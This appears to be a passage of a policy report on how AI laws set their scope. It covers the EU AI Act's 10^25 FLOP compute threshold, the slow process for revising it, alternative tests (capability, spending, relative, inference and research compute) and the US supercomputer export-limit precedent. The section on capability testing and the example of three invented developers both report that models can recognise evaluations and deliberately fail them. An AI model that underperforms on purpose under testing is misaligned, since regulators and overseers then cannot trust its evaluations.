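The Commission would change the threshold through a delegated act, a measure that alters technical parts of an EU law without a new law. The same kind of act could add benchmarks and other indicators. Article 97 of the AI Act and the EU's general rules on lawmaking set out the procedure:

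| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The Commission drafts the act and consults experts from the member states | No limit |
| The public comments on the draft | Usually four weeks |
| The Commission adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote | No limit |
| Parliament and the Council may object | Three months, or six if either asks for an extension |
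| The act enters into force | Usually within weeks of the end of the objection period |

Either Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act, though neither can rewrite it, and they can end the waiting period early if both say they will not object. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. Before the text was final, Emborg argued in Verfassungsblog that these vetoes preserve democratic control, and that quicker adaptation would make the law more effective.

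If drafting took three months, the whole procedure would take roughly seven to ten months. In that time, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 1.9 to 2.5 if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and by a factor of 4 to 7 if it grows tenfold. The procedure is just about fast enough at the slower rate, provided the Commission starts work on a new act as soon as it finishes the last one. At the faster rate, the Commission would have to base the threshold on where it expects the technology to be when the act takes effect.

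The Act is weaker on how a revision begins. The Commission must act "when necessary" for the threshold "to reflect the state of the art", but the Act sets no deadline for deciding whether a change is necessary. The Commission would not obviously break the law by never deciding.

### Guidelines and the Code of Practice

The Commission also has faster tools, such as guidelines. In July 2025 it published guidelines on which models the chapter covers, partly in response to companies' complaints about the burden, as Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reports. The Act gives no compute figure for a general-purpose model, so the Commission supplied one. An earlier draft suggested 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The final version uses 10^23, together with the ability to generate language,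 images or video.

The Commission therefore raised this threshold tenfold in about three months, after one consultation. The change made a considerable difference to small developers. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites an Epoch AI count of at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be, and a lower threshold would have covered many more.

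But guidelines are not binding. They set out for companies how the Commission reads the law, and a court could read it differently. They also cannot replace a number written into the Act. The Commission could change the number for general-purpose models so easily only because the legislators had left it out of the Act, whereas the more important number, which decides who has to test for dangerous abilities, is in the Act.

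The guidelines can still change which models exceed the 10^25 threshold, because their annex explains which operations count towards training compute. Counting more or fewer operations could correct for a threshold that is off by perhaps a factor of two, but hardly by a factor of ten.

Companies may sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with their duties under the Act. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners, and the final version appeared in July 2025, about two months late. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year and update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The safety duties therefore have a timetable for keeping up with the technology, which the threshold lacks.

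The Code's legal effect is limited. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, explains that only harmonised standards, which official European bodies write at the Commission's request, create a legal presumption that a company complies. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. The Code's safety chapter also applies only to models with systemic risk, so a provider whose capable model falls below 10^25 FLOP has no duty to write a safety framework unless somebody establishes that the model belongs in that category.

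### Why the number has not changed

Doubts about the threshold were public six months before the duties applied. In February 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* reported that more efficient methods, distillation and reinforcement learning were making compute a less reliable test, and described the Commission as under-resourced. After DeepSeek's success, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Pinsent Masons that the threshold "should be adjusted over time". He said that many models had probably crossed it and that DeepSeek had shown a company could reach the frontier with less compute. He did not say whether the threshold should go up or down.

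Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio supported revising it, together with a mechanism for rebuttal. The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September 2025.

The Commission could also draw on six studies of how to classify general-purpose models, which its Joint Research Centre had commissioned and published that October. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed adjusting the threshold through regular reviews, with experts and regulators monitoring it between reviews. They also suggested that a company should notify the Commission when it commits resources to a training run, well before the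 run crosses the threshold.

If the Commission had started drafting a delegated act after the September briefing, it could have finished by about July 2026, just before enforcement began. But in February the threshold review was still only listed among the year's priorities, according to an internal note summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note also moved work on the criteria for systemic risk down the list, although the Commission would need those criteria to cover models that the compute threshold misses. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one.

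The official text of 27 July 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act changing it by early December. If efficiency has tripled each year since negotiators agreed on that number three years ago, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP then takes about 3.7 × 10^23 now. That is less than four times the figure the guidelines use to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

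### Who is above the threshold

Nobody has published a full count of the models now above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's list, which stops in mid-2025, names 33 and another 22 that may exceed that level. The count is uncertain because developers rarely disclose training compute. Epoch gives no figure for eight of the 33, including o1 and o3, and its estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

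*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028. If the number grew at a steady rate from 33 in mid-2025 to that range, it would be between about 54 and 86 now. This is a rough interpolation between two sources that may count models differently, but it is consistent with Bertuzzi's report that tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

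The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They probably cannot examine every model above the threshold closely, and time spent on outdated models leaves less for more dangerous ones. This is the best argument for raising the threshold, stronger than the burden on European firms. The only EU company on Epoch's list is France's Mistral, with two models estimated at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Raising the threshold to 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have exempted both, along with GPT-4.

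Raising the threshold to the American level of 10^26 would have exempted far more models. Of the 25 on the list with a numerical estimate, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 exceed that level, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 to 80. On the central estimate, the Commission's workload under the higher threshold would return to its mid-2025 level after about eighteen months.

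Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP weakens the case for raising the threshold to that number. If the Commission had done so in 2025, the law would no longer presume that those models carry systemic risk, and the Commission would have had to establish their capabilities one model at a time. The 10^25 threshold probably still covers most of them, although Anthropic has not published their totals. The Commission may have avoided a mistake by not revising the threshold, but only by luck, because nobody outside Anthropic could have known how much compute these models would use when the decision was due.

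The Commission can designate models below the threshold, which should make the threshold's exact level less important, but it does not seem to have publicly designated any. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, the Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, but no such list seems to have appeared. The Commission may have handled some cases in private. Without the list, outsiders cannot tell which companies have notified the Commission, or whether any of them has rebutted the presumption.

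Some providers were also not complying with the simpler duties when enforcement began. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* checked whether providers had published summaries of their training data. Among Chinese providers, it found a summary only from MiniMax. It found none for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which press reports had compared with the larger American models. If Kimi K3's training stayed below 10^25 FLOP, it would be as good a candidate for designation as DeepSeek was.

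### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The legislators had a chance to fix Article 51 themselves when they amended the AI Act. The Commission proposed the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the final text of 8 July 2026. The law mainly postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, the Act's category for uses such as ranking job applicants. Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026. They now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

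Those duties were late because standards were missing, not because the technology had changed. The Commission asked the European standards bodies to write the standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also cites delays in setting up national authorities. The people who had to carry out the timetable needed more time, even as the compute threshold was becoming outdated for the models it covered.

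The Omnibus also simplified paperwork for smaller companies and gave new enforcement powers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Legislators added the ban to the Commission's proposal during the negotiations, after such tools had spread widely, and it took effect in December 2026. Legislators can evidently respond to a new harm within months when it is visible and few people will defend it.

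The legislators left Article 51, which contains the compute threshold, unchanged in the Omnibus. The Commission had preferred to keep the threshold out of the wider simplification of digital rules because it could change the number without Parliament's help. That was reasonable if it intended to act soon, but the legislators could at least have set a deadline for its duty to update the threshold, which still has none. The Omnibus does set a deadline elsewhere, requiring the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 to deal with overlaps between the AI Act and product-safety law.

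The amendment took a little over eight months from proposal to entry into force. That is about as long as one delegated act would have needed, even though delegated acts are supposed to be a quicker alternative to new legislation.

### Adaptability against predictability

Thibault Schrepel, a law professor at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, blames the Act's design. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, had called for a pause in the Act. Schrepel objected in *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, published in The Regulatory Review, that a pause would only delay rigid rules. The Act began by regulating uses, and general-purpose models made that structure inadequate before it became law. Schrepel expects technology to do the same to the new structure, however broadly legislators define AI.

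Schrepel also criticises how the Act can be revised. Nobody continuously monitors its effects, delegated acts are slow and often political, and the Commission is a bottleneck because it decides what to revise. He wants the law to require data collection on its own results and to set conditions that trigger a revision, such as a given number of reported incidents or level of compliance costs for small firms.

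The history of the threshold supports his point about the bottleneck. By October 2025 the Commission had the legal power, the commissioned research and the support of two large member states, and it still did not act. The history gives less support to his complaint that delegated acts are slow, because the Commission does not seem to have adopted one for Parliament and the Council to delay. A trigger like the one he proposes would have helped by forcing a decision, but it would not have settled whether to raise or lower the threshold. A trigger based on compliance costs would have pushed the threshold up, towards the level that now looks too high in light of Anthropic's disclosure.

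He is also too hard on the design as a whole. The scope test has aged much worse than the duties to test models and reduce systemic risks, which are general enough to have survived several generations of models. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for outside evaluators and for permission to coordinate with competitors on safety, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Europe had written much of this into law a year earlier.

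The main argument for leaving the threshold alone is legal predictability. A company plans a large training run months ahead and has to know which duties will apply when it finishes. If the Commission could lower the threshold at short notice, a developer might start a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP with no safety obligations and finish it with a full set. Investors would have to price in that risk, and small firms would find it hardest to bear. Emborg considered this objection in 2023 and thought that Europe's heavy public investment in AI largely answered it. This is not convincing, because a research grant does not help a company predict what the law will require of it next year.

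The objection is strong against a sudden reduction in the threshold but weak against an increase, which only removes duties. It also applies to designation under Annex XIII, because a company cannot calculate in advance whether the Commission will choose its model. If the Commission left the threshold fixed and relied on designation to cover other models, the law would become less predictable for developers efficient enough to build capable models with compute below the threshold.

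Leaving the threshold unchanged has not given companies much certainty either. The Commission has acknowledged since early 2025 that the threshold should change, but it has not said when, in which direction, or to what number. A developer planning a training run near 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 would be better off with a fixed schedule of revisions, even a strict one.

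## What could a law measure instead of training compute?

Revising a compute threshold changes the number but keeps the measure. A law could use a different measure altogether. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani and colleagues, has a chapter on scope that sorts the options into four groups and finds a precedent for each in older law:

| What the law measures | Precedent | When a developer knows the answer |
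|---|---|---|
| The developer, such as its number of employees | Firms with ten or fewer workers are exempt from some US injury records | Before training |
| The cost of the model, in money or compute | Chemical plants that can emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year need a US permit | Before training |
| The model, such as its test results | Children's products in the US may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | After training |
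| Its impact, such as its number of users | Online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties | After release |

Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to start with the law's purpose. A law meant to spare start-ups can exempt firms by size, while one meant to prevent misuse should use test results. Legislators should then check when the value of each possible measure becomes known, how hard it is to determine and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute did well on all three when lawmakers chose it, and every alternative does worse on at least one.

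### Testing what the model can do

Under a capability test, a developer's duties begin when an evaluation shows that its model has a dangerous ability. For example, an evaluator might test whether the model can break into a copy of a company's network without help. The rule applies however the developer produced the ability, so better algorithms and distillation do not make it obsolete. The idea is older than the compute thresholds in American and European law. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier models as highly capable ones that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety.

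The main difficulty is that test results arrive too late for any duty that applies during training. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that dangerous abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. It also objects that a developer whose duties begin with a bad result has a reason not to look for one. This would be especially harmful because much of what governments know about these risks still comes from the companies' own research.

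Test scores also become less useful as models improve. Suppose a law covers any model that correctly answers 60% of a set of questions about computer security. Once ordinary models answer 95% correctly, the law covers nearly all of them, and the scores no longer distinguish a useful programming assistant from a model that can attack a power grid. Covering every such model would be right if the tested ability were itself dangerous. But most written tests measure knowledge that comes before a dangerous ability, so even a perfect score is weak evidence of danger.

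The result also depends on how hard the evaluator tries, because repeated attempts raise the odds of success. If a law covered models with at least a 50% chance of solving a problem, a model that solves it 2% of the time would be exempt if the evaluator allowed one attempt but covered if the evaluator allowed 35. Legislators would have to specify, or let somebody else specify, the number of attempts, the tools and the time for reasoning, and the right choices change as models get cheaper to run.

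Recent models can often recognise a test, and may then fail on purpose or behave more cautiously than they would in use. A model that breaks into a test network clearly has the ability to do so, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have held back. A capability test is therefore better evidence for bringing a model into a law's scope than for excluding it.

A law could use a model's score on a general capability index, which would avoid some of the trouble of designing a test for each danger. In the LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) argues that companies should commit a quarter of their compute to safety before models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The record is 174, so at the earlier pace of 14 points a year, a model would reach 205 in a little over two years. ptd assumes that the danger doubles every five points,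 but concedes that this is heavily simplified. Nobody knows how a general score translates into danger, and a model can be mediocre overall but very good at designing a virus.

California has tried a more modest use of capability tests. In July 2025 a California Assembly committee amended SB 53 so that developers would have to publish capability thresholds, disclose when a model exceeded one and document their response. Training compute still determined which developers the law covered. The state has also enacted SB 813, which the Governor of California describes as a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models. Outside evaluators would make it harder for a developer to avoid looking for bad results, but they could not test a model before it existed.

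### Testing the developer

In a joint paper, policy analyst Dean Ball and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company instead of the model. Ball joined the White House science office soon after writing it. Their sample statute would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plan to in the current one. Only spending on broadly capable models counts, so an insurer's spending on claims-processing software would not. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and they would also consider a test based only on spending on compute.

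Ball and Ramakrishnan base their approach on financial regulation because they think AI companies are more like banks than drugmakers. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks because a bank's failures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a similar risk with a widely used AI model, whose safety depends on how the company monitors it, who has access to it and what other software it works with.

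A test applied to companies keeps working after changes that make a compute threshold ineffective. In September 2024, about two weeks before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released a preview of o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many leading models at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below SB 1047's threshold. A test based on OpenAI's spending would have covered both models without anyone having to estimate their training compute. Regulators also wouldn't have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one, because they could require reports at regular intervals and before any major decision.

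Some dangers do not come from a single model. A spy might steal a training method that lets a foreign laboratory build its own powerful models, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor a model's behaviour. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company with two models, one that plans and acts skilfully but knows little about biological weapons, and a weaker one trained on secret biological data. The two together are more dangerous than either alone, and a rule based on examining each model separately could miss this.

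Ball complained in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in Hyperdimensional, that compute thresholds give developers another reason to train with less compute. A spending test is harder to escape that way, because the research that makes training efficient also costs money. A company might instead split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators can already treat connected firms as one, for example through the common-control tests in banking law. Such splitting would also be easy to notice, because only a handful of companies are at the frontier.

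The serious objection to general company thresholds is that small developers can build dangerous models. Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek when they warn against such thresholds. They add that measures such as headcount can miss leading AI companies while covering large firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Counting only AI research spending would address this second problem fairly well, but it would still miss efficient small developers.

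Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a company test to need updating much less often than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. That is true if the law is meant to watch the frontier. But a spending threshold goes out of date even faster than a compute threshold if the aim is to control a particular ability. If the compute needed for the ability falls threefold a year and each operation gets 1.3 times cheaper, the cost falls about 3.9-fold a year. A training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $66 million in two years:

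$1 billion / (3 × 1.3)^2 ≈ $66 million

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous abilities spread widely, company regulation may be inadequate for the models behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for those models. Strict controls on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They prefer heavy investment in making infrastructure harder to attack, and argue that the frontier companies would still need special supervision. This is reasonable, but it leaves a small developer with no duties when its model becomes dangerous.

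### Measuring the distance to the best model

A relative test covers every model within a set distance of the current leader, measured, for example, in training compute. Kumar and Manning forecast that, from 2025 to 2028, 14 to 16 new models a year would be within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The number above a fixed threshold, by contrast, grows faster each year. A regulator with a fixed staff would find the relative test much easier to manage.

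Industry complaints about fixed thresholds often compare them with the compute used to train leading models. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks objected that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP he associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). If his figure is right, a law covering models trained with at least a tenth of the leading models' compute would start at 10^26 FLOP and miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Such a relative threshold would rise as training runs grow but would still miss models trained more efficiently.

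Measuring how far each model trails the leader in ability would fix this. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a law could cover every model within 14 points of the leader, which is about a year's progress at the earlier pace. With the record at 174, the law would now cover models that score 160 or more. If that pace held for two years, the leader would score 202 and the threshold would be 188. The law would no longer cover the model that holds today's record, which would be 14 points below the threshold.

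A law could cover only the most capable models at any given time, dropping older models as better ones appear. That is what lawmakers need if they want to study new abilities where they first appear. But dropping older models is a serious fault if lawmakers worry that a model can help someone attack a hospital, because the hospital is no safer when a better model appears elsewhere. Old abilities become harmless only if defences improve enough to stop them.

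Someone also has to measure how far each model is from the best one. Epoch AI is a private research group, and writing its index into law would give its choice of benchmarks great commercial importance. The best model may also be unreleased. If the law counts only public models, a company can train far ahead of them before anyone adjusts the threshold. Counting unreleased models would leave developers unable to work out whether their own models are covered. One company's breakthrough would also free its slower competitors from their duties, perhaps in the middle of a training run.

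An early version of SB 1047 tied its capability threshold to a fixed year. According to *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and also any model expected to match what that much compute would have produced in 2024. As algorithms improved, more models would have come within its scope, and none would have dropped out because the leading models had advanced. But a developer in 2028 would have had to estimate what a training run would have achieved with methods nobody had used for years. Legislators dropped the clause. They could instead have named a few 2024 models and kept them for comparison, although the tests would still have needed replacing.

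### Counting inference and research compute

The simplest way for a law to cover inference, which training-compute thresholds leave out, is to count the operations a provider uses to run its models in a year. A service whose model uses 100 billion parameters would match a training run at the American threshold if it generated 5 × 10^14 tokens a year:

2 × 10^11 FLOP per token × 5 × 10^14 tokens = 10^26 FLOP

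A service's total yearly inference compute mostly measures its popularity. An attack on a computer network that used a billion tokens would take 2 × 10^20 operations, one 500,000th of the service's yearly total. A threshold low enough to cover the attacker would also cover almost every business that uses AI. Yearly inference is quite useful, though, as a measure of how many people depend on a service. A threshold based on it would resemble the EU's rule for platforms with 45 million users, and would count work done by software agents as well as by people.

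Cloud companies are the obvious choice to do the counting, because they already record chip use for billing. Ansari notes that customers who train models are few and identifiable, whereas inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, many sent by programs. Checking what those requests are for raises privacy problems that billing does not. He reviews twenty ways to monitor or control inference and finds that commercial technology for fifteen of them is already in use. They work against moderately skilled users if the company running the model cooperates. None is adequate against a determined government running its own models, and people can run downloaded models on computers that no cloud company monitors.

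Reasoning models also blur the line between training and inference. During reinforcement learning, a model writes many trial answers, using the same kind of computation it uses to answer customers. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimated that compute for this stage was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. That pace could not last once the stage became a large part of the total. Legislators could count the two stages separately, but they would have to guess how much each adds to a model's abilities.

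A law could also count all the compute a company uses for research. This would resolve several disputes about training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count failed runs, the operations that produced artificial training data, or the work of an earlier model that invented a better design. Under a research-compute test, the developer would count all of these. The test would also cover a company that ran thousands of experiments to find an efficient method and then used little compute in the final run.

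Nobody seems to have proposed measuring research compute mainly to decide which companies a law covers, but the accounting methods exist in outline. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would require companies to report regularly how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers, with outside auditors checking the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a log that records each job's purpose, user, model, chips and hours. Dean and Larsen think the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Both proposals are meant for verifying a slowdown, which needs precise figures. Deciding which companies a law covers can tolerate larger errors, since it only requires separating companies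 whose research compute differs by a factor of ten or more.

Hidden chips are a bigger problem than inaccurate logs. In an earlier paper, Ansari reports that software can identify AI training from power and network use with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against companies that disguise their work. He also points out that the existing threshold regimes relied on companies' own compute figures, with no independent technical check. A small developer may also need very little research compute if it copies methods a large one has already found.

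### Joining tests with "and" or "or"

Legislators can combine tests, and how they join them matters more than how many they use. Joining tests with "or" widens a law, while "and" narrows it because a developer that falls below either threshold is exempt. The early SB 1047 covered a model that passed 10^26 FLOP *or* had equivalent ability. The later version kept the same compute threshold but required 10^26 FLOP *and* a training cost above $100 million, so it exempted efficient models that the early version would have covered. SB 53 also uses "and" for its full duties, which spares small firms but cannot correct a compute threshold that misses efficient models.

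Bommasani and colleagues expect no single measure to suit every purpose. LawAI, a legal research institute that commented on a draft of their report, considers compute thresholds effective when legislators pair them with other tools, such as carve-outs. It also fairly points out that few risks rise sharply at a particular number, but governments in every field set thresholds anyway because they have to decide whom a rule covers.

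Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a different mix, in which one large training run brings a company into scope and the duties then cover all its risky activities. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 partly did this by extending duties to a covered company's other foundation models. They call this approach a sensible intermediate step, though its trigger would still have the usual faults of a compute threshold.

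Some researchers would combine several measures into one score. Ansari describes Watson's proposal for a weighted framework that counts compute along with several other sources of ability. A score can reflect more evidence than a single threshold, but somebody has to choose the weights. The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can estimate their compute before training, and this advantage is lost if they can't calculate the score by then.

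### Three invented developers

The differences are easier to see with three imaginary developers. Alder is a leading AI company that trains very efficiently. Birch is a start-up that distils larger models and publishes the result for anyone to download. Cedar is a supermarket chain that has spent heavily on a general assistant for its staff and customers, with unremarkable results. Each cell in the table below gives the figure today and then in two years. Ability scores use the Epoch Capabilities Index scale, and Alder has the leading model throughout.

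| | Alder (large, efficient) | Birch (small, distilling) | Cedar (large, ordinary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run, FLOP | 5 × 10^25, then 2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^24, then 5 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^26, then 8 × 10^26 |
| Yearly AI research spending | $10 billion, then $30 billion | $60 million, then $200 million | $1.5 billion, then $2 billion |
| Yearly research compute, FLOP | 10^28, then 5 × 10^28 | 10^25, then 3 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26, then 1.5 × 10^27 |
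| Yearly inference compute, FLOP | 10^27, then 10^28 | Almost none, since users run the model | 3 × 10^25, then 3 × 10^26 |
| Ability score | 174, then 202 | 152, then 180 | 140, then 155 |

Suppose models become able to break into well-defended networks at a score of 165. This simplification lets us check each test against a correct answer. A good test would cover Alder today, Alder and Birch in two years, and Cedar at neither time.

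Under the combined test in the last row, every model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP must take an outside test before release. A developer has full duties if any of its models shows the dangerous ability, or if it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and its best model is within 14 points of the leader.

| Does the law impose full duties? | Alder: today / in two years | Birch: today / in two years | Cedar: today / in two years |
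|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^26 FLOP | No / Yes | No / No | Yes / Yes |
| Dangerous ability in a reliable test | Yes / Yes | No / Yes | No / No |
| Research spending above $1 billion | Yes / Yes | No / No | Yes / Yes |
| Within 14 points of the leader | Yes / Yes | No / No | No / No |
| Inference above 10^26 FLOP a year | Yes / Yes | No / No | No / Yes |
| Research compute above 10^27 FLOP a year | Yes / Yes | No / No | No / Yes |
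| Combined test | Yes / Yes | No / Yes | No / No |

The compute threshold does worst today because it covers only the supermarket. Every alternative covers Alder, so legislators who care mainly about the largest AI companies have plenty of workable choices. The spending test is probably the best for them, because Alder knows before training whether the test will cover it, and an auditor can check. The drawback is that Cedar would have unnecessary duties, though it can afford them.

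Birch is much harder to cover. In two years its model is better than today's best model, but it still falls outside the relative test because Alder has advanced just as fast. Birch is also far too small for the spending and research-compute tests. Only a test of the model itself brings Birch into scope, and that test has to happen before release because Birch cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

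The combined test gives the same answers as the capability test, but it is safer in Alder's case. Alder's spending and its record with earlier models bring it into scope before training starts, and it stays in scope even if a new model recognises the test and deliberately fails. Birch's spending and record don't bring it into scope, so if its model hides what it can do, the combined test misses Birch just as the capability test does.

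The combined test also keeps a compute threshold, set at 10^24 FLOP. The threshold can be this low because crossing it only obliges a developer to have its model tested, which costs far less than meeting the full duties. But a start-up that learned to match Birch's model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP would be exempt from testing, so someone would still have to keep lowering the threshold.

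## How can rules be revised faster?

If a law sets a numerical threshold, somebody has to keep updating the number. The closest precedent for a compute threshold is the American limit on supercomputer exports, which was also defined in arithmetic operations. Officials had to revise it repeatedly as computers improved. The treaties on chemical weapons and the ozone layer dealt with change in other ways.

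### Supercomputers, 1991–2006

In June 1991 the American and Japanese governments finished talks on keeping supercomputers from countries that might use them to design nuclear weapons and missiles. They defined a supercomputer as any machine faster than 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), according to Public Papers of the Presidents (1991).

The president could raise this limit without a vote in Congress. In 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. The later limits apply to the third tier, which included China and Russia. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked most of the increases.

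| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | No evidence that such machines were beyond control |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | Justification impossible to assess |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian, 12,500 military | Linked computers ignored |
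| August 2000 | 28,000 | Linked computers already reached 70,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Only one of ten companies made machines this fast |
| April 2006 | New measure: 0.75 weighted teraflops | |

From 1993 to 2002 the limit rose almost a thousandfold in about eight years, or roughly 2.4-fold a year:

(190,000 / 195)^(1/8) ≈ 2.4

Cautious estimates put the yearly gain in AI's algorithmic efficiency at about threefold. If that rate is right, officials can evidently revise a number almost as fast as a compute threshold requires.

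American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before they adopt it, but rules that involve military or foreign affairs are exempt. The exemption helped officials act quickly. The increase to 1,500 MTOPS, in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), took effect on the day of publication. Congress later slowed the process by requiring the president to justify each increase in a report and then wait before relaxing exporters' duty to notify the government of sales. According to the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002), the wait was 180 days for the August 2000 increase and 60 days for the next.

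The government justified raising the limits poorly. The 1996 increase relied heavily on a Stanford University study, which concluded that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would soon be impossible to control. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study had no evidence for this, and that the government had not assessed the threat from selling the machines to countries such as China before raising the limit. Energy Department scientists and other officials had already gathered information on how such countries could use the computers to design nuclear weapons, but the government did not use it in the decision. The number of export licences fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997. In its February 2000 testimony, also titled *Export Controls*, GAO said it could not assess the case for the 1999 limits.

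The limit applied to single machines, but GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that by December 2000 people had linked ordinary, freely exportable computers into clusters two and a half times as fast as the limit. Running a cluster well took more skill than building one, so the limit may still have caused some inconvenience. The president's report on the August increase had left out clusters and covered only 22 of 172 known military uses for computers of that speed.

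In January 2002 the government raised the export limit on computers too early. Manufacturers had told officials that servers of about 190,000 MTOPS would soon be sold in large numbers. GAO asked the ten companies named in the president's report and found that only one was making such a server (*Export Controls*, 2002). Commerce officials had not studied the market themselves, which they said was because industry had made its case informally. Similarly, in 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a limit of 2,000 MTOPS, which according to Tech Insider's *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* was exactly the level lobbyists had sought during six weeks of meetings.

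Every revision raised the limit, as manufacturers wanted. A compute threshold meant to track a dangerous ability usually has to be lowered, and developers will often resist that. The supercomputer limits are therefore good evidence that officials can act quickly when industry supports a change, but weak evidence of how quickly they would act if industry opposed it.

Replacing the measure took far longer than changing the number. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the doubts about MTOPS to 1995, when the Stanford study called it a poor basis for controls. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least four times the speed of a "supercomputer" ten years earlier. The Commerce Department dropped the measure in April 2006. According to the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006), people had suggested alternatives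 since 1999, but each was hard to define or required companies to reveal more secrets. The new measure counted only high-precision arithmetic and gave extra weight to specialised machines. The change also needed the agreement of the 40 countries that coordinate such controls.

The bureau also found a related limit of 500 MTOPS elsewhere in its regulations, which officials had overlooked each time they raised the main one. Congress made much the same mistake in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990.

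### AI chips, 2022–2026

The same bureau has restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022. The first rule covered chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 that exchanged data more slowly, and later the similar H800.

| Way for Chinese companies to get computing power | Open from | Government response |
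|---|---|---|
| Chips redesigned to fall below the limits (A800, H800) | Late 2022 | Restricted in October 2023 |
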